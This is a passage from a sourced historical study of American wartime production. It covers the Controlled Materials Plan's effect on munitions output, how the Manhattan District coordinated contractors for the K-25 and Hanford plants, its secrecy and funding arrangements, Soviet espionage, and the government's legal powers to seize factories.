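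They also tested whether output growth changed pace when the plan began. For their main test, they supposed that the trend had changed in a particular month, measured how much this improved the fit to the data, and repeated this for every month. They kept the month that improved the fit most, provided the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. For most series they used monthly changes in output instead of its level, because a drifting series can seem to change trend when it has not. The test can find only one change at a time, so they split the war into two overlapping periods, then checked the results with another test that can find several.

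Total munitions output changed pace twice, in January 1942 and December 1943. It grew by 0.65 index points a month before the first date and by 4.35 points a month between the two, then fell by 0.77 points a month. Its pace did not change around April or July 1943. Among the main types of weapon, only ammunition production sped up between early 1942 and late 1943, from 2.45 to 2.84 points a month in February 1943, two months before the trial began. Gun production slowed in January 1943.

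Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt one possible defence of the plan, that companies had begun to adjust after its announcement in November 1942, because few people trusted the WPB's promises by then. *Business Week* put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported the plan. A company that expected strict rationing in a few months also had good reason to hoard steel in the meantime, which would have slowed production elsewhere.

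The unused allotments are further evidence that metal was not desperately scarce, though they are much more convincing for copper and aluminium than for steel. If steel had been that scarce, agencies would not have left so many allotments unused. But the WPB had allotted more carbon steel than there was, so some allotments were bound to go unused. Even after this, prime contractors held allotments for 3.3 per cent more carbon steel than the expected supply. By contrast, they received allotments for less copper and aluminium than the country expected to have. Copper production had peaked in June 1943, a month before the plan became compulsory, and fell afterwards because orders fell.

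The plan might still have saved metal or labour without raising output. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its peak a few months later. The plan could have contributed at most that much, and most of the gain probably came from building the same ship many times. Steel stocks in the yards hit a low in August 1943 and then rose again, which is hard to explain if the yards had learned to manage with less because of the plan. Munitions output per ton of steel improved a little after the plan began, but it had already been improving.

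Some of the statistical evidence is too weak to show whether the plan worked. In one test, Landon-Lane and Rockoff estimated that the plan added 1.16 percentage points a month to the growth of munitions output. The test allowed for unemployment, since output could grow faster when there were idle workers to hire. The margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of nearly 7.

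A test of trends also cannot show what would have happened without the plan. Output might have fallen earlier, or shortages might have returned. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this is unlikely, because a factory that has trained its workers and found its suppliers can normally keep going as long as it has orders. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it.

The strongest evidence against Janeway is Nathan's remark to the Planning Committee on 29 October 1942 that the plan would have little influence on production in 1943. Metal took months to become finished weapons, and the new allotments would not start until the second quarter. Nathan and Kuznets wanted the WPB to start scheduling production month by month immediately. By the time the plan's metal could have reached the front in quantity, the services were starting to cut their orders.

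Landon-Lane and Rockoff tentatively compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which companies and workers hurried to wherever the government was paying well. After-tax company profits rose by more than 40 per cent in real terms between 1939 and 1942. But the government was also using priority ratings and bans on civilian goods before 1943, and their tests of the Controlled Materials Plan give little evidence of how much those mattered. In 1942 a carmaker was both offered a profitable war contract and ordered to stop making cars, and monthly output figures cannot separate the two effects.

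## How many companies were made to build one project

The K-25 gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge needed thousands of tanks from Detroit, metal barriers from Illinois and pumps from Milwaukee, and the parts had to fit together. An allotment let a company buy steel, and a high rating moved its order up the queue, but neither ensured that its parts would fit those made elsewhere. The companies mostly could not know what the others were making, and a change to one part could require changes to others. The Manhattan District made a few large decisions itself and stationed Army officers close to the companies that did the work.

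### Who decided what

The District chose the processes, the sites and the main contractors, with the approval of the Military Policy Committee. The committee of five that compared plutonium with the other routes in late 1942 also recommended a diffusion plant of 4,600 stages, which would make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 90 per cent concentration. It ranked diffusion first, although the method had not yet produced any enriched uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *The K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg received a letter contract for the design on 14 December and set up Kellex to do the work. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the plant at an estimated construction cost of $100 million, according to the Department of Energy.

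The companies did the detailed design, hired the workers and placed most of the orders, though the District had to approve their subcontracts. Kellex dealt with 96 firms for major equipment alone. Union Carbide, which was to run the plant, joined before the plant was designed. Its representatives inspected possible sites with the District and Kellex on 18 January 1943, the date of its contract.

The District supervised these companies through area engineers, Army officers who administered the contracts in a particular city or plant. The officer in charge of K-25 reported to the district engineer and had several area engineers under him. The table follows the organisation described in the Manhattan District history.

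| Company or laboratory | Job | Army officer or office |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University laboratory | Research on the barrier and the process | Columbia area engineer |
| Kellex | Design and overall engineering | New York area engineer |
| Houdaille-Hershey | Barrier | Decatur, Illinois, branch of the New York office |
| Chrysler | Diffusers | Detroit branch of the New York office |
| Allis-Chalmers | Blowers | Milwaukee branch of the New York office |
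| J. A. Jones; Ford, Bacon and Davis | Construction | Construction officer at Oak Ridge |
| Union Carbide | Operation | Operations officer at Oak Ridge |

A separate office in New York supplied uranium and special chemicals to every plant in the project. It reported directly to the district engineer, so K-25's officers could not take material from the other routes on their own authority.

James Stowers, a reserve officer who had bought construction materials for the Army, became both officer in charge of K-25 and New York area engineer in January 1943. In 1965, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James C. Stowers's Interview*, he said he had only 12 to 15 officers, all reservists, and gave each of them two or three of the supply contracts to look after. He preferred men who had owned a business or held a senior job in a factory.

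Stowers's office was in the same building as Kellex, and he attended its weekly staff meetings, where staff reviewed the state of the whole plant. When Kellex needed something urgently, he already knew why and did not have to wait for a written explanation. His office also did much of the buying, because Kellogg did not want to defend hurried purchases later and refused to place any order above $50,000. Stowers estimated that his staff bought $150 million to $200 million of equipment that a prime contractor would normally have ordered.

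### The barrier and the firms that depended on it

Each stage of K-25 had a diffuser, pumps, a cooler and a control valve. Gas passed through the barriers in the diffusers many times before any of it came out as product. According to an official 1945 account in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, the first stage might have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that left the top of the plant. K-25 therefore needed about 7.5 million square feet of barrier.

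Few companies had the space or the machines to make equipment on this scale. Allis-Chalmers was one of very few firms that had made the right kind of blower, but no manufacturer had made more than about one a week, and the schedule required 30 a day. The District authorised a new factory for the company in February 1943, and builders finished it in June. In Detroit, the District put up a building for Chrysler's truck work so that the company could make diffusers in its existing factory. In April 1943, Chrysler had agreed to make the diffusers before anyone could tell it what the barrier would be, according to the Nuclear Museum.

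Allis-Chalmers was slow even with its new factory. Workers sent any blower that leaked back through the production line, so the same machines went through it repeatedly. Stowers demanded that the company ship every blower it built, including those that leaked, and arranged for Oak Ridge to repair the faulty ones. He recalled that after the first carload of eight, output rose to 40 a day. The machinists whom the WPB moved to Allis-Chalmers in August 1944 may also have helped, and his account does not separate the effects of the two measures.

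The barrier was the hardest part to make. It had to separate the gas and also be strong enough to build with. John Dunning, a Columbia physicist, once brought an early sheet to a staff meeting and announced that the problem was solved. Stowers picked it up and flicked it lightly, and it broke in half.

By early 1943 Columbia had a more promising nickel barrier, and Groves ordered mass production at Decatur, where Houdaille-Hershey had made car bumpers. The company knew how to plate metal. The machines, copied from the laboratory's, were large wheels that carried a continuous ribbon of material in and out of chemical baths. The company was installing them when it became clear that the barrier material was not good enough.

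In November 1943 Kellex developed a better barrier that used part of the Columbia design. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kellex asked to strip the Decatur plant and refit it for the new material, and Groves agreed. The plant was nearly ready, nobody had yet made the new barrier in quantity, and construction at Oak Ridge was already well under way.

The change affected Houdaille-Hershey most. Its workers now had to make the barrier in small pieces and move each batch by trolley between furnaces and baths. A planned extension of about 50,000 square feet, with perhaps a hundred workers, became a plant of several acres. Stowers remembered around 20,000 workers at the peak, but this is probably much too high. Even split across three shifts, they would have had only about 33 square feet each in a five-acre plant. He also remembered 800 miles of process pipe at K-25,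 while the District's history gives 100.

The Decatur plant also needed hydrogen, in quantities too large to bring by truck. Only one American company made suitable equipment for producing it from natural gas. The company had delivered two units to the docks for shipment to the Soviet Union and was working on a third. The District had the State Department stop the order and took all three. The District also took the full output of the industry that made plating equipment. No general priority covered this purchase, so Stowers had to find and persuade an official with enough authority.

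When Houdaille-Hershey still could not produce barrier fast enough, Stowers's officers and the Kellex engineers on site decided to put Union Carbide in charge of production. Houdaille-Hershey's staff now reported to Union Carbide, which would later have to run K-25 with the barrier they made. Houdaille-Hershey would probably have refused to let an ordinary customer put another company in charge of its factory. But the District had paid for the plant, and Kellex and Columbia had supplied most of the process.

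The effect on Chrysler is less clear. Percival Keith, who headed Kellex, stressed a switch from flat barriers to tubes, according to the summary of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Percival Keith's Interview*. A diffuser built for flat sheets would not hold tubes, so the switch must have shaped Chrysler's design, whether or not it came at the same time as the change at Decatur.

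K-25 was able to begin production in March 1945, before every part was ready, because engineers had divided the plant into units of six stages that could start or stop separately. A whole building could also be taken out of the process without stopping the others.

### Chicago physics and DuPont engineering

At Hanford, DuPont did most of the jobs that the District had split among many companies at K-25. DuPont had insisted on complete control from the beginning. Groves and Compton welcomed this because it spared them much of the trouble of coordinating a university and a company, according to the Department of Energy. Compton's Chicago laboratory had invented the process but played a subordinate role.

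DuPont put the project in a separate division of its Explosives Department and made Crawford Greenewalt responsible for dealing with Chicago. He had a small technical group at the company's headquarters in Delaware, whose members travelled between the sites. DuPont lacked physicists, so the group took in the physicist John Wheeler.

Many of the Chicago scientists resented the arrangement at first. Eugene Wigner, who led the design of the water-cooled reactor, wanted a quick and rough way to make plutonium and thought DuPont was unnecessarily slow. He even implied that the company had motives other than making plutonium as fast as possible. His colleague Alvin Weinberg described the dispute in a letter to *Physics Today* (Weinberg 2004, *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*) and thought Wigner's later memoirs contained a silent apology for the suggestion.

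DuPont had its own complaint, which George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, explained in 1986 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Graves's Interview*. The company could decide how to build the reactor, but it had to use Chicago's official data, and the scientists kept recalculating and asking for changes. DuPont's chief engineer finally announced that he would accept no more. Chicago then asked for more fuel tubes, and DuPont added them because the reactor might not have worked without them.

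Graves's job included looking for problems that everyone else had missed. He worried that water from the Columbia River would corrode the fuel, so he had a test rig built with real tubes, uranium and river water. The test showed no corrosion, but the pieces of uranium rattled violently in the flowing water. Engineers fixed this by adding a third rib to each tube to hold the pieces down.

### The extra tubes

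A reactor keeps running only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Physicists call this average *k*. More uranium raises *k*, and anything that absorbs neutrons lowers it. Suppose *k* is 1.01 and a by-product builds up that lowers it by 0.03. The reactor shuts down because *k* is now 0.98. If extra tubes of uranium had raised the starting value to 1.04, *k* would have fallen only to 1.01 and the reactor would have kept running.

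The first Hanford reactor took only 11 months to build, according to Gerber (1995). It started in September 1944 and began to shut itself down within hours. A participant recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that three small teams each calculated how a different pair of fission products would behave if one of them absorbed neutrons strongly, and that xenon-135 turned out to be the cause. Xenon built up while the reactor ran, absorbed neutrons and stopped the reaction, then decayed and allowed it to start again. Physicists had missed this earlier because they had made their measurements at almost zero power.

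Wigner's design had 1,500 tubes, and the reactor had 2,004. Operators loaded more of the spare tubes with uranium until it made up for the neutrons the xenon absorbed. The reactor settled at steady power with about 1,950 tubes loaded, according to Bankoff (2004), *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, another letter in *Physics Today* by a former member of the project.

People who were there disagree about who deserves the credit for the extra tubes. The usual story, as in Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning*, is that DuPont installed them over the objections of scientists who thought this too cautious. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work, with ordering a margin of one third. Wheeler told Weinberg that Graves had made the decision, while another witness said Enrico Fermi had suggested the larger reactor. Graves said he and Greenewalt had insisted on a 10 per cent margin,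 on top of the tubes Chicago had asked for.

The increase from 1,500 to 2,004 tubes is about a third, which fits Bankoff's account. It also fits Graves's if Chicago's late change had already raised the number to about 1,820. These accounts all date from decades later and cannot settle the question, but in each of them DuPont built in spare capacity. It did so without knowing about xenon. Wigner had a good reason for the smaller number, because Compton had told him in 1942 to design for only 200 tons of uranium. More uranium was available by the time DuPont joined, and the additional tubes used about 50 tons of it.

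Without the spare tubes, the reactor might still have produced some plutonium. The participant quoted by the Nuclear Museum claimed only that it could not have reached its planned output of 250 grams a day without more fuel. Bankoff was more pessimistic, because engineers could hardly have enlarged a radioactive reactor behind thick shielding. Either way, a smaller reactor would have delayed the plutonium.

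The handover from laboratory to company was simpler at Y-12. Ernest Lawrence brought about 20 people from Berkeley to start up each new unit, then passed it to Tennessee Eastman's operators, mostly young women with little schooling. Nichols recalled in the Voices of the Manhattan Project interview that these operators were producing more than Lawrence's scientists. Lawrence did not believe him and told his team to try harder. The operators still produced more, because they turned the knob as instructed while the scientists stopped to wonder why the needle had moved.

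### Several routes at once

In late 1942 nobody could tell which method of producing bomb material would work. If each of three methods had an even chance of succeeding in time, a government that picked one would fail half the time, and a government that pursued all three would fail one time in eight, provided the risks were independent. They were not entirely independent, since the methods competed for the same engineers and craftsmen, but the argument for pursuing several was still strong when a delay could matter more than the expense.

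Pursuing several routes at once was expensive. K-25 cost about $550 million by mid-1946, roughly a quarter of what the whole project had spent by the end of the war, and the District expected the final figure to reach about $640 million. The routes also competed for workers, so the District recruited for Oak Ridge east of the Mississippi and for Hanford west of it, which kept its own contractors from bidding against each other for the same welders.

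The District could also change how much of the enrichment each plant would do. In August 1943 Groves asked Kellex for the cost and completion date of four versions of K-25, which would enrich uranium to 5, 15, 36.6 or 90 per cent. He chose 36.6 per cent and left the remaining enrichment to Y-12.

Much of the appeal of stopping at 36.6 per cent uranium-235 was that it took fewer stages. Each stage of a diffusion plant multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a number slightly larger than 1. Going from natural uranium to 36.6 per cent raises that ratio about 80-fold, and going to 90 per cent raises it about 1,250-fold. Because these gains multiply, the lower target needs about three fifths as many stages. The District had planned 4,600 stages and built 2,892, which is close to that proportion.

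Y-12 gained even more from combining the two plants, which let each do the part of the job that suited it. Y-12's beams had to carry every atom of the uranium, useful or not. To process one kilogram of uranium-235, it would have to handle 140 kilograms of natural uranium but only 2.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 36.6 per cent.

In early 1945 the District again considered making K-25 enrich uranium further, but dropped the idea in March after studying what both plants could do. It authorised K-27, a smaller plant of 540 stages that would feed partly enriched uranium into K-25 and so increase the supply to Y-12. K-27 was almost a copy of one section of K-25, with only the changes that were necessary or would cause no delay. A company that owned only the diffusion plants would have had little reason to keep making partly enriched uranium for a rival.

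### What made the companies work together

The project had one customer, one goal, a deadline, ample money and someone who could settle disputes. Historians often credit the arrangement's success to conditions like these, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for money. K-25 was expected to cost $100 million to build but cost about five times that, even though the main plant had shrunk by more than a third. Nichols said that the District always had enough money to pay for its orders and, if necessary, close down the project. Because it did not ask for the full cost at the start, it could begin work that Congress might have rejected had it known the final cost.

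There is also good evidence that the District could settle disputes. Groves chose the barrier, Stowers's officers put Union Carbide in charge at Decatur, and DuPont had the final say at Hanford except on the physics. But the District's authority was strongest over companies working in plants it had paid for. Bankoff recalled that three Chicago academics had to persuade the Aluminum Company of America to make Hanford's tubes on the only machine long enough, which was then making wing parts for bombers. The academics had a government directive to stop that work, but it still took considerable effort to convince the company's officials.

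The District could direct a company more easily when it was the only customer, as Allis-Chalmers shows by contrast. Allis-Chalmers could not move machinists from its main plant because Army and Navy officers wanted their own orders finished. Its president told Stowers that he could not hold the officers off any longer and that they had never heard of the Manhattan District. It was the only company that Stowers could not handle without help from someone above Groves.

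It is harder to show that a shared goal helped. Most workers and many managers did not know what they were making, so the bomb could not have inspired them. Judging by their choices in 1943 and 1945, the goal probably mattered more to Groves and his officers, who could compare every plant by how much usable material it would deliver and when.

The deadline gave the District a reason to start several routes and build factories early, but it led Houdaille-Hershey to install machines for a barrier that did not work. It is uncertain whether urgency made companies more cooperative. Stowers thought that many suppliers, and to some extent Kellogg and Union Carbide, wanted to be able to leave quickly if the project failed, since they could earn good profits elsewhere with the same workers and machines.

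All five conditions were present at once, and nobody ran a similar project without them, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The companies' own skill is another explanation. Chrysler was originally told to make the diffusers of solid nickel, which resists the corrosive gas, but doing so would have used up the entire American supply. The company instead proposed a thin layer of nickel on steel, which took about a thousandth as much nickel, according to the Nuclear Museum. Kellex and the Columbia scientists opposed the idea. Nichols later said that the project would have had to stop if the plant had needed solid nickel.

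## Secrecy and the division of knowledge

The Manhattan District kept most of the companies that built K-25 from knowing what the others were making, so they could not have settled its design among themselves. Under a rule called compartmentalization, each person could learn only what their own task required. Officers enforced the rule to guard secrets, but it also gave them more control over the contractors. A company that wanted to know whether changing its part would cause trouble elsewhere had to ask the District or a prime contractor that the District had chosen to inform.

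### How the Army divided the work

Scientists began limiting what they shared before the Army joined the project. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing research on splitting uranium, and in 1940 a committee persuaded most American scientists to agree, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The civilian agencies that ran the uranium work until 1942 also required compartmentalization, but mainly in research.

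The Army also divided knowledge among factories. The Manhattan District insisted on dividing up the blueprints for its plants so that no one reader could learn much about the whole. Its equipment orders barred companies from making and assembling an item in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, it told their managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. A firm that made half a machine and shipped it elsewhere for assembly could not test the complete machine, so it had to rely on its customer to tell it whether its half was made correctly.

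The District also limited what the laboratories could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves met Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, to set the rules. They agreed to exchange only information that would help the work at both places, and only through people named in the agreement. The agreement barred several subjects, including production reactors, weapons and the timetables for various parts of the work. The scientists had to ask the district engineer or Groves about anything it did not cover. Neither laboratory could plan around the other's timetable, so Groves's office had to coordinate the two.

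### Clearances, code names and fences

The District investigated the people who worked on the project and looked more closely at those who had recently arrived from countries under German, Italian or Japanese control. It accepted some people who seemed risky because scientists and technicians were scarce. Groves weighed the danger against what each person could contribute.

Oppenheimer's was the most important clearance case. He had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife and brother were former members. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the party. Pash suggested replacing him, training a possible successor, or warning him that the government knew about his past, and recommended the warning. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "irrespective of the information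 which you have", because he considered him essential. Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

Officials used code names for sites, materials and well-known scientists. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94 and Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas. The main sites were remote, and military police guarded their checkpoints day and night, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Censors read the mail at Los Alamos. Nichols told Voices of the Manhattan Project that the District did not censor letters at Oak Ridge but openly listened to some telephone calls. About 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge and another 40,000 came in each day, so the District could hide its purpose but not its existence.

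In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had feared that this would do more harm than good, and the request did reveal to newsrooms across the country which words were sensitive. Compliance was voluntary and imperfect. Later that year several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service mentioning secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

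### What companies and workers knew

A few senior executives knew what the project was for. Gosling writes that on 1 June 1945 DuPont's Walter Carpenter, Tennessee Eastman's James White and executives from Westinghouse and Union Carbide met the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy.

The District tried to control what the companies told outsiders. Its inspectors checked how contractors stored documents, and its security officers reviewed their letters, their recruiting and the statements they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they registered shares. Investors used these statements to judge companies, so the District was in effect policing what shareholders could learn. When a contract ended, the company had to return its secret papers or arrange to protect them.

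Secrecy also made a company depend on the Army to protect its reputation. When DuPont began looking for housing for thousands of workers near Hanford in the spring of 1943, local people blamed the company for the disruption, and newspapers printed rumours that it could not answer. The Army's area engineer, Franklin Matthias, and his staff went to meetings of local clubs to defend DuPont.

Most workers knew only about their own site, and often not what it made. Nichols said that a carpenter at Oak Ridge worked from his plan and did not worry about what the building was for. The women who operated the electromagnetic plant needed some explanation, so their training included false ones, such as that they were making a catalyst for gasoline that would let bombers fly further. The District classified this story as secret, which made it more convincing.

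The District could not tell most workers why silence mattered, so it appealed to their patriotism through films, leaflets in pay packets and stickers on telephones.

### Why the liaison office could vouch for itself

The War Production Board had to decide whether the Manhattan District's orders should go ahead of others without knowing what the goods were for. It let the District's Washington liaison office certify the District's need for AAA ratings, and the Army's supply staff checked the reports afterwards. The staff could count the ratings, but they could hardly tell whether Oak Ridge needed a particular pump that month.

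The WPB used the same method for labour. In May 1945 it sent its local committees a list of urgent programmes, reproduced in the Manhattan District's history, to help them decide which factories should get scarce workers first. An agency that wanted a high rating for a parts supplier normally had to prove that the shortage of parts was delaying the finished product, that no other supplier was adequate and that ordinary priorities would not be enough. For a factory working for the District, the committee needed only a statement from its Army member that A. C. Johnson, the head of the liaison office, had recommended the rating. The Navy had a similar arrangement for four secret projects of its own.

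Railways needed a different version of this arrangement. Several times in the winter of 1944–45, the Office of Defense Transportation stopped nonessential freight in the eastern half of the country. The District's shipments were too varied and too secret for a general exemption, so its area offices reported each car that was held up. The District then vouched for the car, and the Army's Transportation Corps told the railway to move it. The District recorded no delays from these stoppages.

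The liaison office also helped a Canadian atomic project called NRX get equipment from American manufacturers. Its officers followed up on the project's orders and put its applications through the WPB, while hiding the Canadian connection from the companies and government agencies they dealt with.

This system was quick, but only the District could judge whether its requests were reasonable. Secrecy also hid problems from officials who might have helped, as it did at the Thordarson transformer factory.

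### The WPB's published rules

The WPB worked largely through published orders. Any manufacturer could read the rules for getting steel, check whether its product was in Class A or Class B, and appeal if an order caused it unreasonable hardship. A manufacturer did not need to trust an official's account of what other companies had to do, because the same order applied to them. The District's contractors followed these rules too, and its area offices kept them informed of changes.

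Some WPB documents were confidential. The May 1945 list was for officials only, although it explained how they should rate each factory.

Published rules suited the WPB because it directed thousands of companies that already knew how to make their products. It could stop car production without sending an officer to every car factory. The District had to send officers to its most important suppliers, partly because it could not put its reasons in writing. The District's method would have been very hard to extend to the whole economy.

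### Hiding the money

Groves applied the need-to-know rule to members of Congress as well, although Congress had to vote the money. According to Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), the District's funds came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and from a War Department heading called "Expediting Production". Both also paid for other work, so members could not tell from the budget how much was for the bomb. Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, occasionally mentioned the project in general terms to a House subcommittee in closed sessions.

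By early 1944 the District expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help from congressional leaders. With Roosevelt's approval, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed the Speaker and the majority and minority leaders of the House on 18 February. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven members learned about the project's history, its cost and the likely power of the bomb, and promised to get the money approved without public discussion.

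In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee to let him move more money to the project. He told its members that the government had already spent $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection. Later that month he told three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He may have said this to end the conversation politely, but Nichols also remembered that Patterson knew the sums and the general progress, not the details. If so, Patterson could not have defended the project's technical choices even in private.

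### Truman's inquiry and Engel's complaint

In June 1943 Truman's Senate committee, which investigated waste in war contracts, began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for what happened there.

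Nichols remembered that Roosevelt had made the request, but there is stronger evidence that Stimson did. Less than two years after the inquiry, Patterson reminded Stimson in the memorandum that the War Department had refused to let the committee visit Pasco and that Stimson had written to the committee about it. Truman did not know that the project existed until he became President in April 1945.

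Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the appropriations committee, was harder to put off. He had heard rumours of waste, and War Department officials had already talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge once. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. Much of his meeting with Patterson was about land, housing and roads. Two friendlier congressmen suggested showing him a rough breakdown of those costs, and Patterson recommended it. Stimson and one of the two, John Taber, then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House, in return for a chance to visit some of the project's sites.

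In May, five members of the appropriations committee, including Engel and Taber, spent two days at Oak Ridge, guided by Groves and Nichols. They went home convinced that the government had spent the money well. Their approval is weak evidence that it had, because a two-day tour led by the project's managers is far from an audit.

Engel's questions also show that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the project's spending as well as from learning about the bomb. A congressman did not need to understand uranium to judge whether a house or a road had cost too much. Outside scrutiny would have been useful because the government was repaying its main contractors' costs, but for most of the war only the District's own auditors and officers could check the spending. Nichols doubted that anyone could hide such a large project in peacetime, and added that "you should not be permitted to".

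### Did secrecy slow the work?

The scientists complained most about compartmentalization because they were used to discussing their results freely. After the war, the physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee that the policy had kept people from realising they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said.

Nobody can check that figure, and it is a weak argument against Groves. The government had approved full-scale uranium plants by the end of 1942, three months after he took over, so most of the delay must have happened under the civilian agencies. The figure is still an argument against compartmentalization, which those agencies had also practised. Szilard said on another occasion that important matters "gradually leak through anyway". If he was right, the rule probably delayed the scientists less than he claimed.

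Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month because he found the secrecy policy depressing and thought he would be more useful at his old company. Some of the people closest to Groves had milder doubts. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more people should be exempt from the restrictions, and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict.

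Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He claimed that it made people more efficient, since they concentrated on their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity. At the electromagnetic plant, the operators who simply followed instructions did produce more than the Berkeley scientists, but somebody had already worked out what those operators needed to know. In research nobody can be sure of that in advance, so the rule was much riskier in the laboratories. The physicist James Franck, who disliked it, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that it had wasted talent and "precious time".

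### The spies

The District investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The District never confirmed any sabotage by enemy agents.

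Investigators found no German or Japanese espionage, which could mean that secrecy worked or that neither country tried hard. But in February 1943 American agents learned that the Soviet Union was getting information about Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. Further investigation showed that employees there were passing it to Communist Party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them to keep them under watch. In 1944 investigators found another spy there and several suspects at the Chicago laboratory. One of those dismissed from Chicago, a reserve officer, had taken highly secret papers with him to an Army post in Canada, where officials confiscated them from his luggage.

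The most damaging spies were at Los Alamos, and the District did not discover any espionage there until after Japan's surrender. The spies included David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, and Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come with the British scientific team. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Fuchs learned a substantial part of the technical knowledge needed for the bomb and passed it on.

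Compartmentalization limits what one disloyal person can give away, so a machinist making barrier material in Illinois could have told the Soviet Union very little. It does not protect against someone whose job requires the secrets. Los Alamos had to bring together the knowledge needed to design a bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, was one of the physicists working on the design.

On 24 July 1945 Truman told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, who had been collecting information on the project for more than two years before Truman learned of it.

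## Refusal, seizure and the influence of business on the agencies

DuPont and Tennessee Eastman hesitated before joining the bomb project and bargained over their terms. But a law already in force let the government order a company to make something and seize its factory if the company refused.

### What the law allowed

The power came from section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940, the law that started the peacetime draft. The President could place an order, through the Army or the Navy, with any company for goods of a kind it usually made or could make. The company had to fill the order ahead of its other work, at a fair price. If it refused, the President could take the plant at once, and the people responsible risked up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

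Compulsory orders suited rifles much better than plutonium. DuPont could have argued that nobody was yet capable of making plutonium by the pound, and a court might have agreed. Even a valid order would have gained Groves little, because he wanted DuPont's best engineers to solve problems that nobody had solved, and he could not have proved that a reluctant company was holding them back.

From October 1941 the President could also requisition machinery and materials needed for defence. He had to pay fair compensation, and he could use the power only when the need was urgent and the government could not get the property on reasonable terms.

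Congress widened the seizure power in 1943, after nearly 500,000 coal miners went on strike. Roosevelt put the mines under government control that May, then vetoed a bill giving him clearer authority for such seizures. He argued that its rules on strikes would provoke more of them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Congress overrode him on 25 June. The new law, the War Labor Disputes Act, let the President immediately seize any plant or mine equipped to produce things useful to the war effort. It also made encouraging a strike in a seized plant a crime.

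The 1943 Act did this partly by amending section 9, so most later seizures over strikes rested on a provision that Congress first wrote for companies that refused orders.

### Why the government seized plants

Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a list of past seizures to his opinion in a 1952 Supreme Court case about steel mills (available on Justia). The list includes about 50 seizures over labour disputes up to Japan's surrender, some covering whole industries such as coal or the railways. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) also puts the number at more than four dozen.

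The list has a separate section for seizures unrelated to labour. Its first seven entries run from November 1941 to January 1944.

| Owner | Seized | Recorded reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand River Dam Authority, Oklahoma | November 1941 | The state defaulted on a federal loan and missed the deadline for completing the power project | Federal officials replaced the managers and completed it |
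| Brewster Aeronautical | April 1942 | Poor management, late aircraft | New directors and officers; returned after a month |
| Triumph Explosives | October 1942 | $1.4 million of apparent bribes to procurement officers | New directors and officers; prosecutors indicted former officials |
| Howarth Pivoted Bearings | June 1943 | Poor management | The Navy ran it until August 1945 |
| Remington Rand (one plant) | November 1943 | Faulty bombsight parts, late deliveries | The Navy supervised the plant until September 1944 |
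| Los Angeles Shipbuilding | December 1943 | High costs, late ships | Another shipbuilder ran it for the rest of the war |
| York Safe & Lock | January 1944 | Poor management, late deliveries | The Navy ran most of the company |

These seven owners lost plants because they did government work they had taken on badly or dishonestly, not because they turned down an order. In the First World War, by contrast, the War Department seized two manufacturers, Federal Enameling & Stamping and Mosler Safe, in September 1918 for failing to fill compulsory orders.

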